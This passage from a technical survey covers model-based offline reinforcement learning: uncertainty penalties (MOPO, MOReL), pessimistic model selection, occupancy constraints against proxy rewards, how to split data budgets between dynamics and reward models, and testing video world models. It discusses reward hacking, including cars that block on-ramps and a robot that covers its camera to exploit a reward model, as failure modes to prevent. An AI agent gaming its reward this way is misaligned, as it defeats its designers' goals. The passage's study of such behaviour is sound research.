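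Suppose instead that the recordings contain a lot of holding and no waving. The errors for holding fall to 0.005 and 0.0001, while the learned dynamics wrongly predict that waving immediately drops the second cup into the rack. Without a penalty, waving scores 99.05 and holding 98.5. With the penalty, waving scores 0 and holding about 97, so the robot holds the cup.

The factor γH makes the theoretical penalty severe. At H = 100, a transition error of slightly more than 1% makes the penalty larger than the largest possible reward for a step.

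### MOPO and MOReL

Two papers from May 2020 brought this idea to learned dynamics. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty λu from each reward, where u bounds the one-step error of the dynamics. Its guarantee has the same form as step 3 but without the reward part, because the theory treats the reward as known. The guarantee implies that the trained policy should do about as well as the policy that collected the data, since the model is most accurate along that policy's path.

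When the reward is unknown, Yu and colleagues suggest treating it as an extra coordinate of the next state, so that one error estimate covers both the dynamics and the reward. If the error is measured by total variation, the penalty is too large. For example, when the true reward is 0.50 and the model predicts 0.51, the predicted and real outcomes never coincide, so the total variation is 1 and the penalty is about H. Under the identity, a penalty of 0.01 would be enough. Measuring the distance between outcomes instead avoids the problem, but it requires a Lipschitz value function, which Yu and colleagues consider generally impossible to verify in the offline setting.

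Yu and colleagues' working version trains several networks, each of which outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state and the reward. The penalty is proportional to the largest spread any network predicts. It therefore includes reward uncertainty, but gives it the same weight as uncertainty in any state coordinate, whereas the identity gives transition errors a weight up to γH times larger than reward errors. They tune λ by hand and acknowledge that the estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees".

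MOPO beat the unpenalized method it builds on, the branched rollouts of Janner and colleagues, on 11 of 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded behaviour for simulated walking and running robots. Its average score was 36.7 against 23.5, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The gap was much larger when a four-legged robot had to learn to run at an angle from recordings of it running straight ahead. The penalized policy earned a total reward of 2,531 and the unpenalized one 14.

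*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) sets a hard boundary between known and unknown state-action pairs. A detector marks a pair as known if it can guarantee a transition error of at most α. Every unknown pair leads to an absorbing state called HALT, which gives a large negative reward at every step. Yu and colleagues point out that their softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and return to familiar states, while in MOReL a policy can never return after an unknown action.

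MOReL's analysis also assumes a known reward. For rewards between −1 and 1, and ignoring errors in the start state and the planner, its regret bound is

4γαH² + 2H × E[γ^T],

where T is the step at which the best policy first takes an unknown action in the real world. At H = 100 and α = 0.0001, the accuracy part is about 4 points out of a possible range of 200. If the best policy leaves the known region at step 200, the other part adds 27 points. If it leaves at step 500, it adds 1.3. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline algorithm can avoid a loss of this kind, apart from a logarithmic factor.

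*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that both methods assume a known reward and proves a guarantee for a version of MOReL that also learns the reward. If "known" also requires a reward error of at most ε_r, the identity implies that the regret bound grows by 2Hε_r, or 10 points for ε_r = 0.05 at H = 100.

A detector that checks only the dynamics does not protect against errors in the learned reward. The robot that blocks its own camera to exploit an error in the reward model moves through ordinary, well-predicted states, so the detector never sends it to HALT.

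Kidambi and colleagues call an action unknown when four dynamics models disagree by more than a tuned threshold. They report an average score of 64.4 on D4RL, against 36.6 for MOPO. Without the halt state, the same training often matched earlier methods, but on three of the four robots performance could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates. With the halt state, the value in the pessimistic world never substantially exceeded the real value. The method in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends a rollout early when it enters a flagged region. This is equivalent to planning in a world like MOReL's, except that the absorbing state gives a reward of 0 instead of a large negative reward.

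### Planning for the worst plausible world

Penalizing each step separately amounts to assuming the worst at every step, even if no single world could be that bad everywhere. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, instead apply pessimism when choosing among whole models. The version of their algorithm that Wang and colleagues analyse has three steps.

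1. Find the candidate model that gives the recorded transitions the highest likelihood.
2. Keep every candidate whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of that model's.
3. Score each policy by the lowest value it has in any of the kept models, and choose the policy with the highest score.

With high probability the true model is among those kept, so a policy's score, which is its lowest value in any kept model, can't exceed its real value. The chosen policy scores at least as high as any comparison policy π, so its regret against π is at most V(π) minus π's score. The model that gives π this score fits the data nearly as well as the best one does, so it can be badly wrong about π only where the data are thin.

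The guarantee needs only partial coverage, meaning that the data have to cover only π. Earlier results for fitting a model and planning in it without pessimism needed good coverage of every policy. Wang and colleagues' horizon-free bound applies to this algorithm. They show that the regret shrinks like 1/K when the real dynamics are deterministic, compared with 1/√K in general, where K is the number of recorded trajectories. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to run the algorithm efficiently.

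Uehara and Sun assume a known reward and call the extension to an unknown one "straightforward". It is if the recordings contain true rewards, since the algorithm can keep pairs of dynamics and reward models that fit both kinds of data. The value under the worst pair then accounts for the interaction between the two errors. If the labels come from a judge with systematic mistakes, the true reward may not be in any of the kept pairs, in which case the lower bound fails.

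The same difficulty arises when no candidate has the right dynamics. In *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification*, Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2023) choose a policy and a dynamics model together. In their example, each candidate model can be accurate in only one of several regions of the world. A single fitted model is then poor everywhere, but for each policy some model is accurate where that policy goes. The error term in their regret bound covers only the comparison policy's path, though its coefficient is 6H³, compared with 2γH² in the proof above. They assume a known reward as well.

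Solving a robust Markov decision process means finding the policy with the best worst case over a given set of possible environments. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) allows both the rewards and the transitions to vary. It proves that uncertainty about the reward alone is equivalent to subtracting, in each state, a term that depends only on the policy's action probabilities there. If the squared reward errors across a state's actions sum to at most 0.1², the term is 0.1 for a policy that always takes one action and 0.07 for one that splits evenly between two. If each action's reward can be wrong by up to ε_r independently, every policy loses the same ε_r per step, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

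Uncertain transitions add a term that also depends on the value function. With total variation, the loss is at most γδ times the difference between the best and worst next-state values, which can be much less than γδH. Suppose the learned cup never slips and gives a reward of 1 per step, and the real world could differ by δ = 0.01 and ε_r = 0.05. Subtracting the fixed penalty of 1.04 from each step's reward gives holding the cup a value of −4. The robust value is higher, at 47.7, because a cup that is already likely to slip later is worth less than 100, so each possible slip loses less value. Lobel and Parr's tight bound gives the same guarantee, so no higher guarantee is possible for this policy.

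To keep the calculation manageable, most such methods choose the worst case separately in each state, so they can't account for a common cause of errors in different states.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

An engineer can keep the agent near a policy whose behaviour is familiar instead of estimating where the models are wrong. *Correlated Proxies* does this for reward errors. It calls a learned reward a correlated proxy if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a base policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

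One of its examples is a simulated road with a few autonomous cars among human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes while everyone drives normally, but cars trained to maximize it learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely while other drivers waited indefinitely.

The paper's bound uses the χ² divergence, which measures how far the new policy's occupancy d differs from the base policy's occupancy d_b. It is the average of (d/d_b − 1)² under d_b. Both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy.

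1. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1−ρ²) times a leftover part that is uncorrelated with the true reward.
2. Moving from d_b to d changes the average of the leftover part by at most √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
3. So the gain in proxy reward is at most ρ × (gain in true reward) + √((1−ρ²)χ²).

Rearranging gives

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1−ρ²)χ²)] / ρ.

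For example, let ρ = 0.9 and let the proxy reward rise by 1.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward rises by at least 0.70 standard deviations. If χ² is 25, the bound is −0.75, so the new policy may be worse than the one it replaced.

The common alternative, used in training chatbots from human feedback, limits how far the policy's action probabilities move from those of a trusted policy. This works for chatbots because the whole response counts as one action, but it is a weak constraint over many steps. A robot that copies a trusted policy but has a 1% chance of dropping the cup at each step has almost the same action probabilities as that policy, yet at γ = 0.99 it spends about half its discounted time without the cup. *Correlated Proxies* proves that, with few exceptions, penalties on action probabilities cannot give a general lower bound on true reward.

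The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with each constraint at its best strength. Rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands, and higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no constraint | Action probabilities constrained (KL) | Occupancy constrained (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
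| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, unconstrained training did worse than the base policy and training with the occupancy constraint did better, though in the pandemic task the gain was only a small part of what was possible. Choosing the best constraint strength required the true reward, which an engineer wouldn't have.

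Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This replaces the bound with ρ × (proxy gain) − √(1−ρ²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²). In the example with χ² = 4, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.70 to 0.77. They report better worst-case reward than the original method across their test tasks, and similar true reward.

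### One occupancy constraint for both errors

*Correlated Proxies* trains in the true dynamics, so its experiments don't test dynamics errors. But the Cauchy–Schwarz step carries over to a learned world. Let g be the bracket in the mirror identity, (r̂ − r) + γ(P̂ − P)V, and let d_b be the occupancy of real recordings from a trusted policy. Then

|V̂ − V| ≤ H × (|mean of g| + √(χ² × variance of g)),

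where the mean and variance are over the recordings, and χ² compares the new policy's occupancy in the learned world, d̂, with d_b. One constraint covers both errors because both are inside g. It also avoids the question of what reward an impossible picture deserves, since g is evaluated only on recorded states.

The camera-blocking robot's reward model is wrong on one recorded frame in 1,000. If the learned dynamics are exact, g has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.032. A policy that blocks the camera permanently has a χ² of 999, so the bound on its error is 100 points, which equals the actual overestimate. Capping χ² at 1 limits the error of any allowed policy to 3.3 points.

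One obstacle is that g contains the policy's real value V, so a correlation or variance measured for the trusted policy can change during training. Another is that constraining the reward may not be enough. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that wrong rewards can reproduce any ranking error that wrong dynamics cause, but the reward that reproduces all the effects of wrong dynamics on value is r̂ + γ(P̂ − P)V̂, which also changes with the policy.

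The other obstacle is that χ² is infinite if the learned world generates any state that the recordings lack. Generated video nearly always contains such states, even under the trusted policy. An engineer can compare compressed descriptions of the frames instead, but then the constraint doesn't detect errors in whatever the compression discards.

### Can anyone measure the uncertainty?

All these guarantees depend on an estimate of the model's error. Suppose the real cup slips 1% of the time, the learned model predicts that it never slips, and the transition error is estimated at 0.001. With exact rewards, the penalized value of holding the cup is 90, but the real value is 50, so the supposed lower bound is 40 points too high.

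Uncertainty estimates based on a model's predicted spread mix randomness with ignorance. A model that correctly predicts a 50% chance of a slip has a large spread but no error, while a model that confidently predicts a firm grip might still be wrong despite its small spread. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that disagreement-based measures also mix the two, and that researchers have interpreted the same penalty as a measure of either one.

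The models in an ensemble also share training data. If every recording shows a blue cup, five success detectors trained on them may all give 0 to a red one, and because they agree, there is no uncertainty penalty. In a chatbot task, Liu and colleagues found that an ensemble of reward models gave only a limited improvement in true reward over the reference policy, and a lower worst-case reward than their own method.

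Occupancy constraints rely on a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the new policy's states from the base policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the original implementation updated the discriminator too rarely, so the new policy still visited states that the base policy never reached. Longer training reduced those visits. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the discriminator flagged no unfamiliar states for any policy, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may fail to recognize rare ones.

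Uncertainty is harder to estimate in large generative models. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for diffusion models, which generate predictions by removing noise step by step. The method uses a discrepancy measure like MOReL's because diffusion models don't output a variance as MOPO's networks do, and training several of them takes too much computation. If the discrepancy is between samples from a single model, a model that makes the same mistake in every sample will look certain.

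For states that the real world can't produce, one option is to put the whole penalty on the dynamics model and none on the reward model. If a video model has a 1% chance per step of drifting into such frames, that drift alone adds a penalty of 0.99 per step at a horizon of H = 100. The penalty covers any score the detector gives those frames, but it also removes nearly all the reward from policies that are otherwise good.

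Recent methods still tend to penalize one error at a time. *MOBODY* (2025) learns both a dynamics model and a reward model, and trains the reward model on predicted next states as well as real ones, which should help it score generated states. Its penalty is the largest standard deviation among seven transition models' predictions, with no term for the reward model's error. Liu and colleagues constrain reward errors but train in the true dynamics, so they have no dynamics error to penalize. Neither design can test whether penalizing both errors is better than penalizing only the larger one.

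Some researchers question the use of penalties. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) objects that sample-by-sample penalties don't account for how uncertain transitions affect long-term reward. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that pessimism can hurt generalization by keeping the agent out of useful states.

Uehara and Sun had already analysed one alternative, which repeatedly draws a random model from those that are plausible given the data and improves the policy a little in each. A policy that exploits one model's error will usually do badly in the next, so no explicit penalty is needed. However, the guarantee is weaker, because it holds on average over worlds drawn from the designer's prior beliefs and can fail in a world that the designer considered unlikely.

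## Should a limited budget go to better dynamics or better rewards?

A penalty keeps an agent away from the learned models' errors, but reducing those errors takes data, and the two models need different kinds. A dynamics sample is a recorded state, action and next state. A reward sample is a state and action with the true reward attached, which may require a person's judgement or a slow test. Dividing the budget also requires knowing how much each error falls with each additional dollar, which the exchange rate γH (99 at a horizon of 100) leaves out.

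### The best split

Timor and colleagues assume that both errors follow power laws in the number of samples:

ε_dyn = A_d × N_dyn^(−α) and ε_r = A_r × N_r^(−β).

Each transition costs c_dyn, each reward label costs c_r, and the total budget is fixed. The goal is to minimize the Lipschitz bound on the value error, H ε_r + H w ε_dyn, where w = γL_r(1 + L_π)/(1 − γκ) is the weight on dynamics error.

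1. Let D = H w ε_dyn be the dynamics part of the bound and R = H ε_r the reward part. One more transition shrinks D by about αD/N_dyn, and one more label shrinks R by about βR/N_r.
2. At the best split, the last dollar must buy the same reduction in either place, or moving it would help. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that common reduction, αD/N_dyn = λc_dyn and βR/N_r = λc_r.
3. Dividing the first equation by the second gives (c_dyn N_dyn)/(c_r N_r) = αD/(βR).

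Both parts are convex in the sample counts, so this is the only minimum. The money spent on each model should be proportional to its part of the bound times its exponent. Writing out D and R gives the theorem:

N_dyn/N_r = (α/β) × w × (c_r/c_dyn) × (ε_dyn/ε_r).

The first factor favours the model that learns faster from extra data. The second, w, rises with the discount and the Lipschitz constants, so long horizons and dynamics that change sharply call for more transitions. The third favours whichever sample is cheaper. The last is the ratio of the errors at the best split, which depends on the sample counts, so the formula can test whether a split is optimal but does not give the best split directly. If αD/(βR) is larger than the current ratio of spending on transitions to spending on rewards, the next dollar should go to transitions.

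### What the learning curves imply

Timor and colleagues measured the exponents in one synthetic environment, whose dynamics and rewards are neural networks with frozen random weights. The state has 12 dimensions and the action has 4. They trained models on seven sample sizes N, from 2,000 to 200,000, with 100 random seeds at each size. The mean squared error on held-out data was 0.34 × N^(−0.11) for the dynamics and 90.4 × N^(−0.96) for the reward. Ten times as much data cut the dynamics error by 22% and the reward error by 89%. The reward error may fall faster because the reward model predicts one number and the dynamics model predicts twelve.

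The two exponents don't always differ. In 30 linear control problems in the same paper, both were close to 1. The exponents were also fitted to average squared errors, whereas the bound uses the largest errors. Taking square roots halves both exponents and doesn't change their ratio, but the largest errors may shrink more slowly than the average ones.

The model that learns faster gets most of the money only until its error is small, so a ninefold difference in exponents doesn't determine the split on its own. The table applies the spending rule to the square roots of the fitted curves, with w = 1. The budget is in units of the price of one transition.

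| Budget | Share spent on rewards, label costs the same as a transition | Share spent on rewards, label costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 75% | 96% |
| 1 million | 38% | 79% |
| 100 million | 13% | 43% |

Most of the table extrapolates beyond the range of the fits, so only the pattern matters. As the budget grows, a larger share of it goes to the dynamics. When labels are more expensive, they take a larger share of the budget even though the engineer buys fewer of them, about 7,900 instead of 383,000 at the middle budget.

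The weight w is the weak point of the theorem. When Timor and colleagues computed it from global Lipschitz constants in the 30 linear problems, the predicted ratio of transitions to labels was too high in every problem, typically by a factor of about 2,000. They attribute this to the constants, which describe the worst pair of states anywhere. But replacing L_f with its measured counterpart changed the dynamics coefficient by a factor of only about 2.4, so that constant explains little of the gap.

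They also tried measured sensitivities, meaning how much a policy's value changes when the dynamics or the reward moves a small step from the true function towards the learned one. On 18 small problems with curved value functions, the median prediction was within about 5% of the best ratio. On nine other problems, the typical error was 8% with measured sensitivities and a factor of two with worst-case constants. Measuring sensitivities requires the true dynamics and rewards, and they concede that this "may be impractical at scale".

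An engineer can roughly estimate the same quantity without a Lipschitz constant by halving the data for one model, retraining it, and measuring how much the value error grows for a few test policies that have also run in reality, then doing the same for the other model. Under the power laws, the ratio of the two increases is roughly αD/(βR), the ratio in which to divide the budget. The test can mislead if the two errors offset each other, because improving one model alone may then make the value error worse.

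### Noise averages out and bias does not

The power law for rewards assumes that enough labels would remove the error. This is true if an annotator is noisy and scores an attempt worth 0.5 sometimes as 0.4 and sometimes as 0.6, but not if the annotator is biased and always scores it 0.6.

Timor and colleagues compare the two for REINFORCE, the classical policy-gradient method. It runs the policy K times for T steps and estimates the direction in which the policy's value rises fastest:

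ĝ = average over rollouts of Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) Gₜ,

where Gₜ is the discounted sum of rewards from step t onwards. Let g be the true gradient, and let each reward carry independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². Then

E[ĝ] = g and Var[ĝ] ≤ Var₀ + σ²TW²H²/K.

Var₀ is the variance with exact rewards, and W² is the average over rollouts of the largest squared length of ∇log π in each rollout. The proof fixes a rollout. Because ĝ is linear in the rewards, the noise then adds a weighted sum of zero-mean terms to it. Each weight is a discounted sum of the gradients for the actions up to that step, and its length is at most H times that of the longest gradient. The T terms are independent, so their variances add, and averaging over K rollouts divides the sum by K.

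Now let the reward model add a fixed bias b(s, a), and let B be the expected discounted sum of b along a rollout. The expected squared error of the gradient is

E‖ĝ − g‖² = Var₁/K + ‖∇B‖²,

where Var₁ is the variance from a single rollout. More rollouts shrink only the first term. A bias that adds the same total to every policy has ∇B = 0 and does no harm. For the camera-blocking robot, ∇B points towards blocking, and a million rollouts only estimate that direction more precisely.

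The result about noise holds only if the error on each reward is independent. A frozen reward model makes the same mistake each time the agent returns to a state, so all its errors act as bias, including those caused by random noise in its training labels. Averaging doesn't remove errors in the learned dynamics either, because more imagined rollouts give a better estimate of the gradient in the learned world, not the real one.

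When the labels are noisy but unbiased, the engineer can choose between many cheap ones and a few good ones. If labelling one rollout costs c, the number of rollouts a fixed budget covers is proportional to 1/c. The variance due to noise is then proportional to c × σ²(c), where σ²(c) is the noise variance of a single label at that cost. Timor and colleagues advise choosing the c that minimizes this product.

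- If σ² falls as c^(−p), buy the best labels when p is above 1 and the cheapest when p is below 1. At p = 1 the price makes no difference. Averaging several independent annotators is an example of p = 1.
- If σ² falls in a straight line to zero at some finite price, buy either perfect labels or the cheapest ones. Anything in between is worse.
- If some noise remains at any price and the rest falls as 1/c, buy the cheapest labels.

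This rule ignores Var₀, the variance that would remain with exact rewards, which also shrinks with more rollouts. Suppose a cheap judge costs 1 per rollout with noise variance 0.09, and a panel costs 5 with noise variance 0.01. Cost times variance is 0.09 for the judge and 0.05 for the panel, so the panel is better. But if Var₀ is 0.9 on the same scale, the products become 0.99 and 4.55, and the cheap judge is much better. If generating each rollout also costs 100, the products are about 100 and 96, and the panel is slightly better again.

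### A little real execution, used to correct the rest

True rewards take an unusual amount of computation to obtain when an AI agent is trained to do machine-learning research. The agent writes code for a data-science competition, and scoring that code means running it in its own sandbox, often training a model on a GPU. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) replaced most of these runs with predictions from a world model. This model is a copy of the agent's underlying language model, with no extra training. It reads the task and the code and predicts what running the code would return, including the score.

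The predicted score is modeled as r̂ = r + b + ξ, where r is the true score, b is the bias and ξ is noise with mean zero. About 10% of the groups of attempts, called anchor groups, are also run for real. Their pairs of predicted and true scores are used to make two corrections.

The first fits a monotone curve from predicted to true scores and applies it to all predictions. The correction begins after 200 pairs, and the curve is refitted after every 64 new ones so that it can track the world model's errors as the agent changes. The second weights real and predicted groups in the gradient by the inverse of their variances. When the corrected predictions disagree more with the true scores, the anchor groups get more weight, up to four times that of the others.

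Let b be the largest bias, s the step size, and V_wm and V_real the variances of the gradient from one group with predicted and real scores. After m updates on predicted scores alone, the expected shortfall from the best achievable score is at most

(1 − sμ/4)^m Δ₀ + 32M²b²/μ + 4LsV_wm/μ.

Δ₀ is the initial shortfall, M bounds the length of ∇log π, and L and μ describe the shape of the objective. The first term vanishes with training. Smaller steps shrink the third term, but neither training nor step size affects the second. The corrections divide the bias term by about 1 + m/m₀, where m₀ is a constant and logarithmic factors are ignored, and divide the variance term by 1 + V_wm/V_real.

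The proof relies on strong assumptions. One is that any policy with a small gradient is close to the best one, which rules out getting stuck. Another is that the average predicted score never falls as the true score rises. A solution that the world model scores highly but that fails when run breaks this assumption, and no monotone curve can correct its score without also changing the scores of good solutions. The analysis also treats all error as error in the score. The agent gets feedback over up to four turns, but the bound has no separate term for simulated feedback that misleads the agent.

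Yang and colleagues trained agents with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters and tested them on competitions outside the training set. The scores in the table are average percentiles on the human leaderboards.

| Source of rewards | GPU-hours (4B / 9B) | MLE-Dojo (4B / 9B) | DSBench (4B / 9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | none | 7.3 / 9.6 | 17.1 / 23.9 |
| Real execution only | 883 / 1,174 | 15.2 / 18.8 | 25.7 / 31.2 |
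| World model only | 269 / 330 | 12.9 / 16.1 | 23.1 / 28.0 |
| World model with anchors and corrections | 286 / 349 | 16.4 / 21.6 | 28.8 / 32.8 |

For the smaller agent, 17 extra GPU-hours of training raised the score by 3.5 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on the other. Mixing the real and predicted scores without corrections gave only 13.5 and 25.3. Across both agents and benchmarks, correcting the bias added 2.2 to 2.8 points to the uncorrected mixture, and reweighting alone added 0.9 to 1.7.

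The corrected method also scored higher than real execution on all four averages. The theory doesn't predict this, because scoring every group by execution has no bias and the least noise. One of the benchmarks has only 14 held-out competitions, so a 1.2-point lead there is weak evidence by itself.

The method also improved a robot policy on the LIBERO benchmark. The policy's success rate was 37.4% before reinforcement learning, 38.3% after training with true outcomes alone, 39.2% with predicted progress alone, and 41.2% with both signals. The rollouts ran in the benchmark's own simulator, so this experiment tests only errors in the reward.

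### Accuracy where the policy goes

Which samples to buy can matter as much as how many. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study an agent with a fixed set of recorded transitions and a budget for labelling a few of them. For a class of problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they bound the regret by

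(a term fixed by the transition data) + 2kH × √(average of σ_r² under d*).

Here σ_r(s, a) is the reward model's uncertainty, k is a confidence factor, and d* is the occupancy of the truly best policy. More reward labels do not reduce the first term. The second term depends only on uncertainty at the states and actions the best policy visits, so labels elsewhere do little to tighten the bound.

Because nobody knows that path in advance, their method uses the policy learned so far as a guide and labels states that are both uncertain and likely to lead to states that currently look valuable. They report that a few labels gave performance close to full labelling. An earlier study, *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025), found that no simple rule for choosing labels was best in every domain, but that labelling the states a policy visits most was generally effective with a small budget.

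For the dynamics, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose choosing the model whose worst value error over all policies is smallest:

minimize over P̂ the maximum over π of |V − V̂|.

Searching over all policies is hard, so they replace the value error with a bound. With exact rewards and an L_v-Lipschitz V̂, each term γ(P̂ − P)V̂ in the exact formula for V̂ − V is at most γL_v times the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Therefore

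max over π of |V − V̂| ≤ γL_v × max over π of H × E_d[Wasserstein distance].

The right-hand side is a reinforcement learning problem in the real environment, with the model's one-step error as the reward. An agent that solves it seeks out the model's mistakes, and the model then trains on the agent's transitions. Dann and colleagues prove that, as agent and model training alternate, the averaged model and the averaged data distribution approach an equilibrium. The proof requires the agent and the model each to do as well, on average, as their best fixed choice in hindsight. It also requires an objective that is convex in the predicted distributions, which neural-network weights don't guarantee.

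The same scheme can search for errors in a learned reward as well as in the dynamics if the agent's reward is |r − r̂| plus a weighted transition error. When transition error is measured in total variation, the weight is γH, the same exchange rate as before. The experiments use only next-state errors to guide data collection, so they don't test the combined reward.

Dann and colleagues first tried the method on five simulated control tasks, with starting data that under-represented difficult regions such as ground contact and joint limits. In those regions, its prediction error was 1.55 to 2.20 times smaller than that of a model fitted only to the starting data. Its average error over all states was also smaller in four of the tasks. In the fifth, a pendulum, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081.

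They then trained policies only inside the finished simulators. Each method had a million steps in the real environment to build its simulator. The policies came close to the best real return on all four tasks tested when the data came from error-seeking collection, but failed on three when it came from an ordinary reward-seeking agent. The implementation fits the final simulator by ordinary likelihood training, so the advantage seems to come mainly from which transitions the agent collected.

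An agent that seeks out its model's errors can waste its budget on ones that don't matter, such as errors in predicting the shape of clouds or how a fallen robot tumbles. Dann and colleagues therefore add some of the task reward to the agent's objective, which keeps the search near competent behaviour. Their method requires an agent that can choose what new real experience to collect, and they tested it only on control tasks.

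The two approaches seem to disagree about where accuracy matters. Zhang and colleagues' bound requires it only along the best policy's path, but the reward-seeking agent in the second experiment presumably collected plenty of data along good paths and still produced a poor simulator. The results differ because the bound assumes pessimism, while the policies in the simulator experiment had no pessimism penalty, so the model had to be accurate wherever optimization might take them.

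## What do the bounds say about training agents in generated worlds?

One minute of video at 24 frames per second is 1,440 steps. If the learned dynamics have a transition error of 0.001 per frame, up to 1 − 0.999^1440 = 76% of generated rollouts may have diverged from reality by the last frame. Even if a reward model scores each attempt only once, at the end, and is always correct, the success rate in the generated world could be wrong by up to 76 percentage points. Lowering this bound to 5 points would require a transition error of about one in 28,000 per frame.

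The table gives the same limit for other lengths. The shorter robot tasks in the LIBERO benchmark take about 220 frames, and collecting diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 actions.

| Transition error per step | 220 steps | 1,440 steps | 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20% | 76% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 2% | 13% | 86% |
| 0.00001 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 18% |

If a reward arrives on every frame instead, the safe horizon for a transition error of 0.001 is about 33 steps, or 1.4 seconds of video. Agents trained in generated worlds have improved at real tasks, even though these limits suggest that long tasks are nearly hopeless in such worlds. The mismatch arises partly because the transition error, δ, is the wrong measure of error for video.

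### Total variation between frames

Total variation counts any difference that a perfect observer could detect, whether or not it matters to the task. *PrimeSim* (2026) presents a video world model for robot manipulation that generates frames of 192 × 256 pixels, each with three colour values, so a frame contains 147,456 numbers. Suppose camera noise perturbs each number independently with standard deviation σ, and the generated frames have the right noise but are too bright by 0.01σ. No person could see the difference, but the total variation between real and generated frames is 0.945, because an observer who averages all 147,456 numbers can usually detect the shift. With δ that close to 1, the bound is near its maximum after one step.

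A pixel average has the opposite fault, since it can be low even when a video misses a cup slipping out of a gripper, which may change only a few pixels. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) asked people whether 128 generated robot videos looked the same as the recordings they were meant to reproduce. Three standard measures of image similarity had correlations of only 0.39 to 0.42 with the answers.

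An engineer could define δ over a coarser description, such as where the cup is and whether the gripper holds it. The theorems still apply if the policy's action, the detector's output and the next coarse state depend on the frame only through that description. A policy that reads raw frames meets this condition only approximately, because a change in lighting may change its action.

### Errors that an engineer can measure

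The most direct test is to run the same policies in the generated world and in the real environment and compare their success rates. This measures V̂ − V itself, without estimates of δ or ε_r, but it requires real attempts.

An easier test is to replay recorded actions in the generated world and check whether the outcome matches the recording. In *World-VLA-Loop*, the generated video showed the right outcome in 89% of replays across six LIBERO tasks, with 50 replays per task. If mistakes came at a constant rate over 220 frames and each one changed the outcome, the rate would be about 0.0005 per frame. At that rate, 53% of one-minute videos at 24 frames per second would end with the wrong outcome. The rate is unlikely to stay constant, because image quality deteriorates as the video gets longer and becomes too poor for reinforcement learning beyond about 300 frames. Still, the success rate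 measured in the generated world can be more accurate than the individual outcomes, because false successes and false failures offset each other.

Drift shows up in longer tests. *PrimeSim* includes rollouts of 61 to 105 seconds, at 10 frames per second, that start from one real frame and then depend only on the model's own output. It measures their similarity to the recording with PSNR, in decibels, where higher is closer. Between the first and last 32 frames, PSNR fell by 18.3 decibels for a version trained on short clips and by 8.4 for one trained to continue its own output over whole episodes. A better-organized memory reduced the fall to 6.0. The figures confirm that drift depends on training, but we can't tell from them whether the model misplaced a cup or got the shade of the background wrong.

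Outcome scores come closer to what the bound requires. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) chained 324,000 generated segments into full robot episodes of 20 to 30 segments each. Three annotators compared each episode with a real reference and scored it from 0 to 3. Videos with the right outcome score 2 or 3, depending on their fidelity, and the rest score 0 or 1. The average mixes outcome with appearance, so the share of episodes scoring at least 2 would better measure how often the outcome is right. From these scores and a benchmark of 2,989 paired trajectories, Ma and colleagues conclude that following the actions faithfully over long horizons matters more for evaluating policies than short-term visual realism.

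The detector needs its own test on generated rollouts, because its error on recordings leaves out the interaction term. In *World-VLA-Loop*, for a cube-pushing task on a physical robot, the generated video showed the right outcome in 84% of replays and the predicted reward was right in 78%. For a cup-placing task, the video was right in 90% and the reward in 94%. The reward head takes the video model's internal representation as input, so it could be right where the picture is wrong, although the 4-point difference on cup placing is only two replays out of 50.

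### Ranking finished policies

Choosing among finished policies requires less accuracy than training a new one. Quevedo and colleagues trained a video model, which later papers call WorldGym, on recordings of several kinds of robot and on rollouts in the LIBERO simulator. They then ran robot policies inside the model and had GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, judge from the video whether each attempt succeeded.

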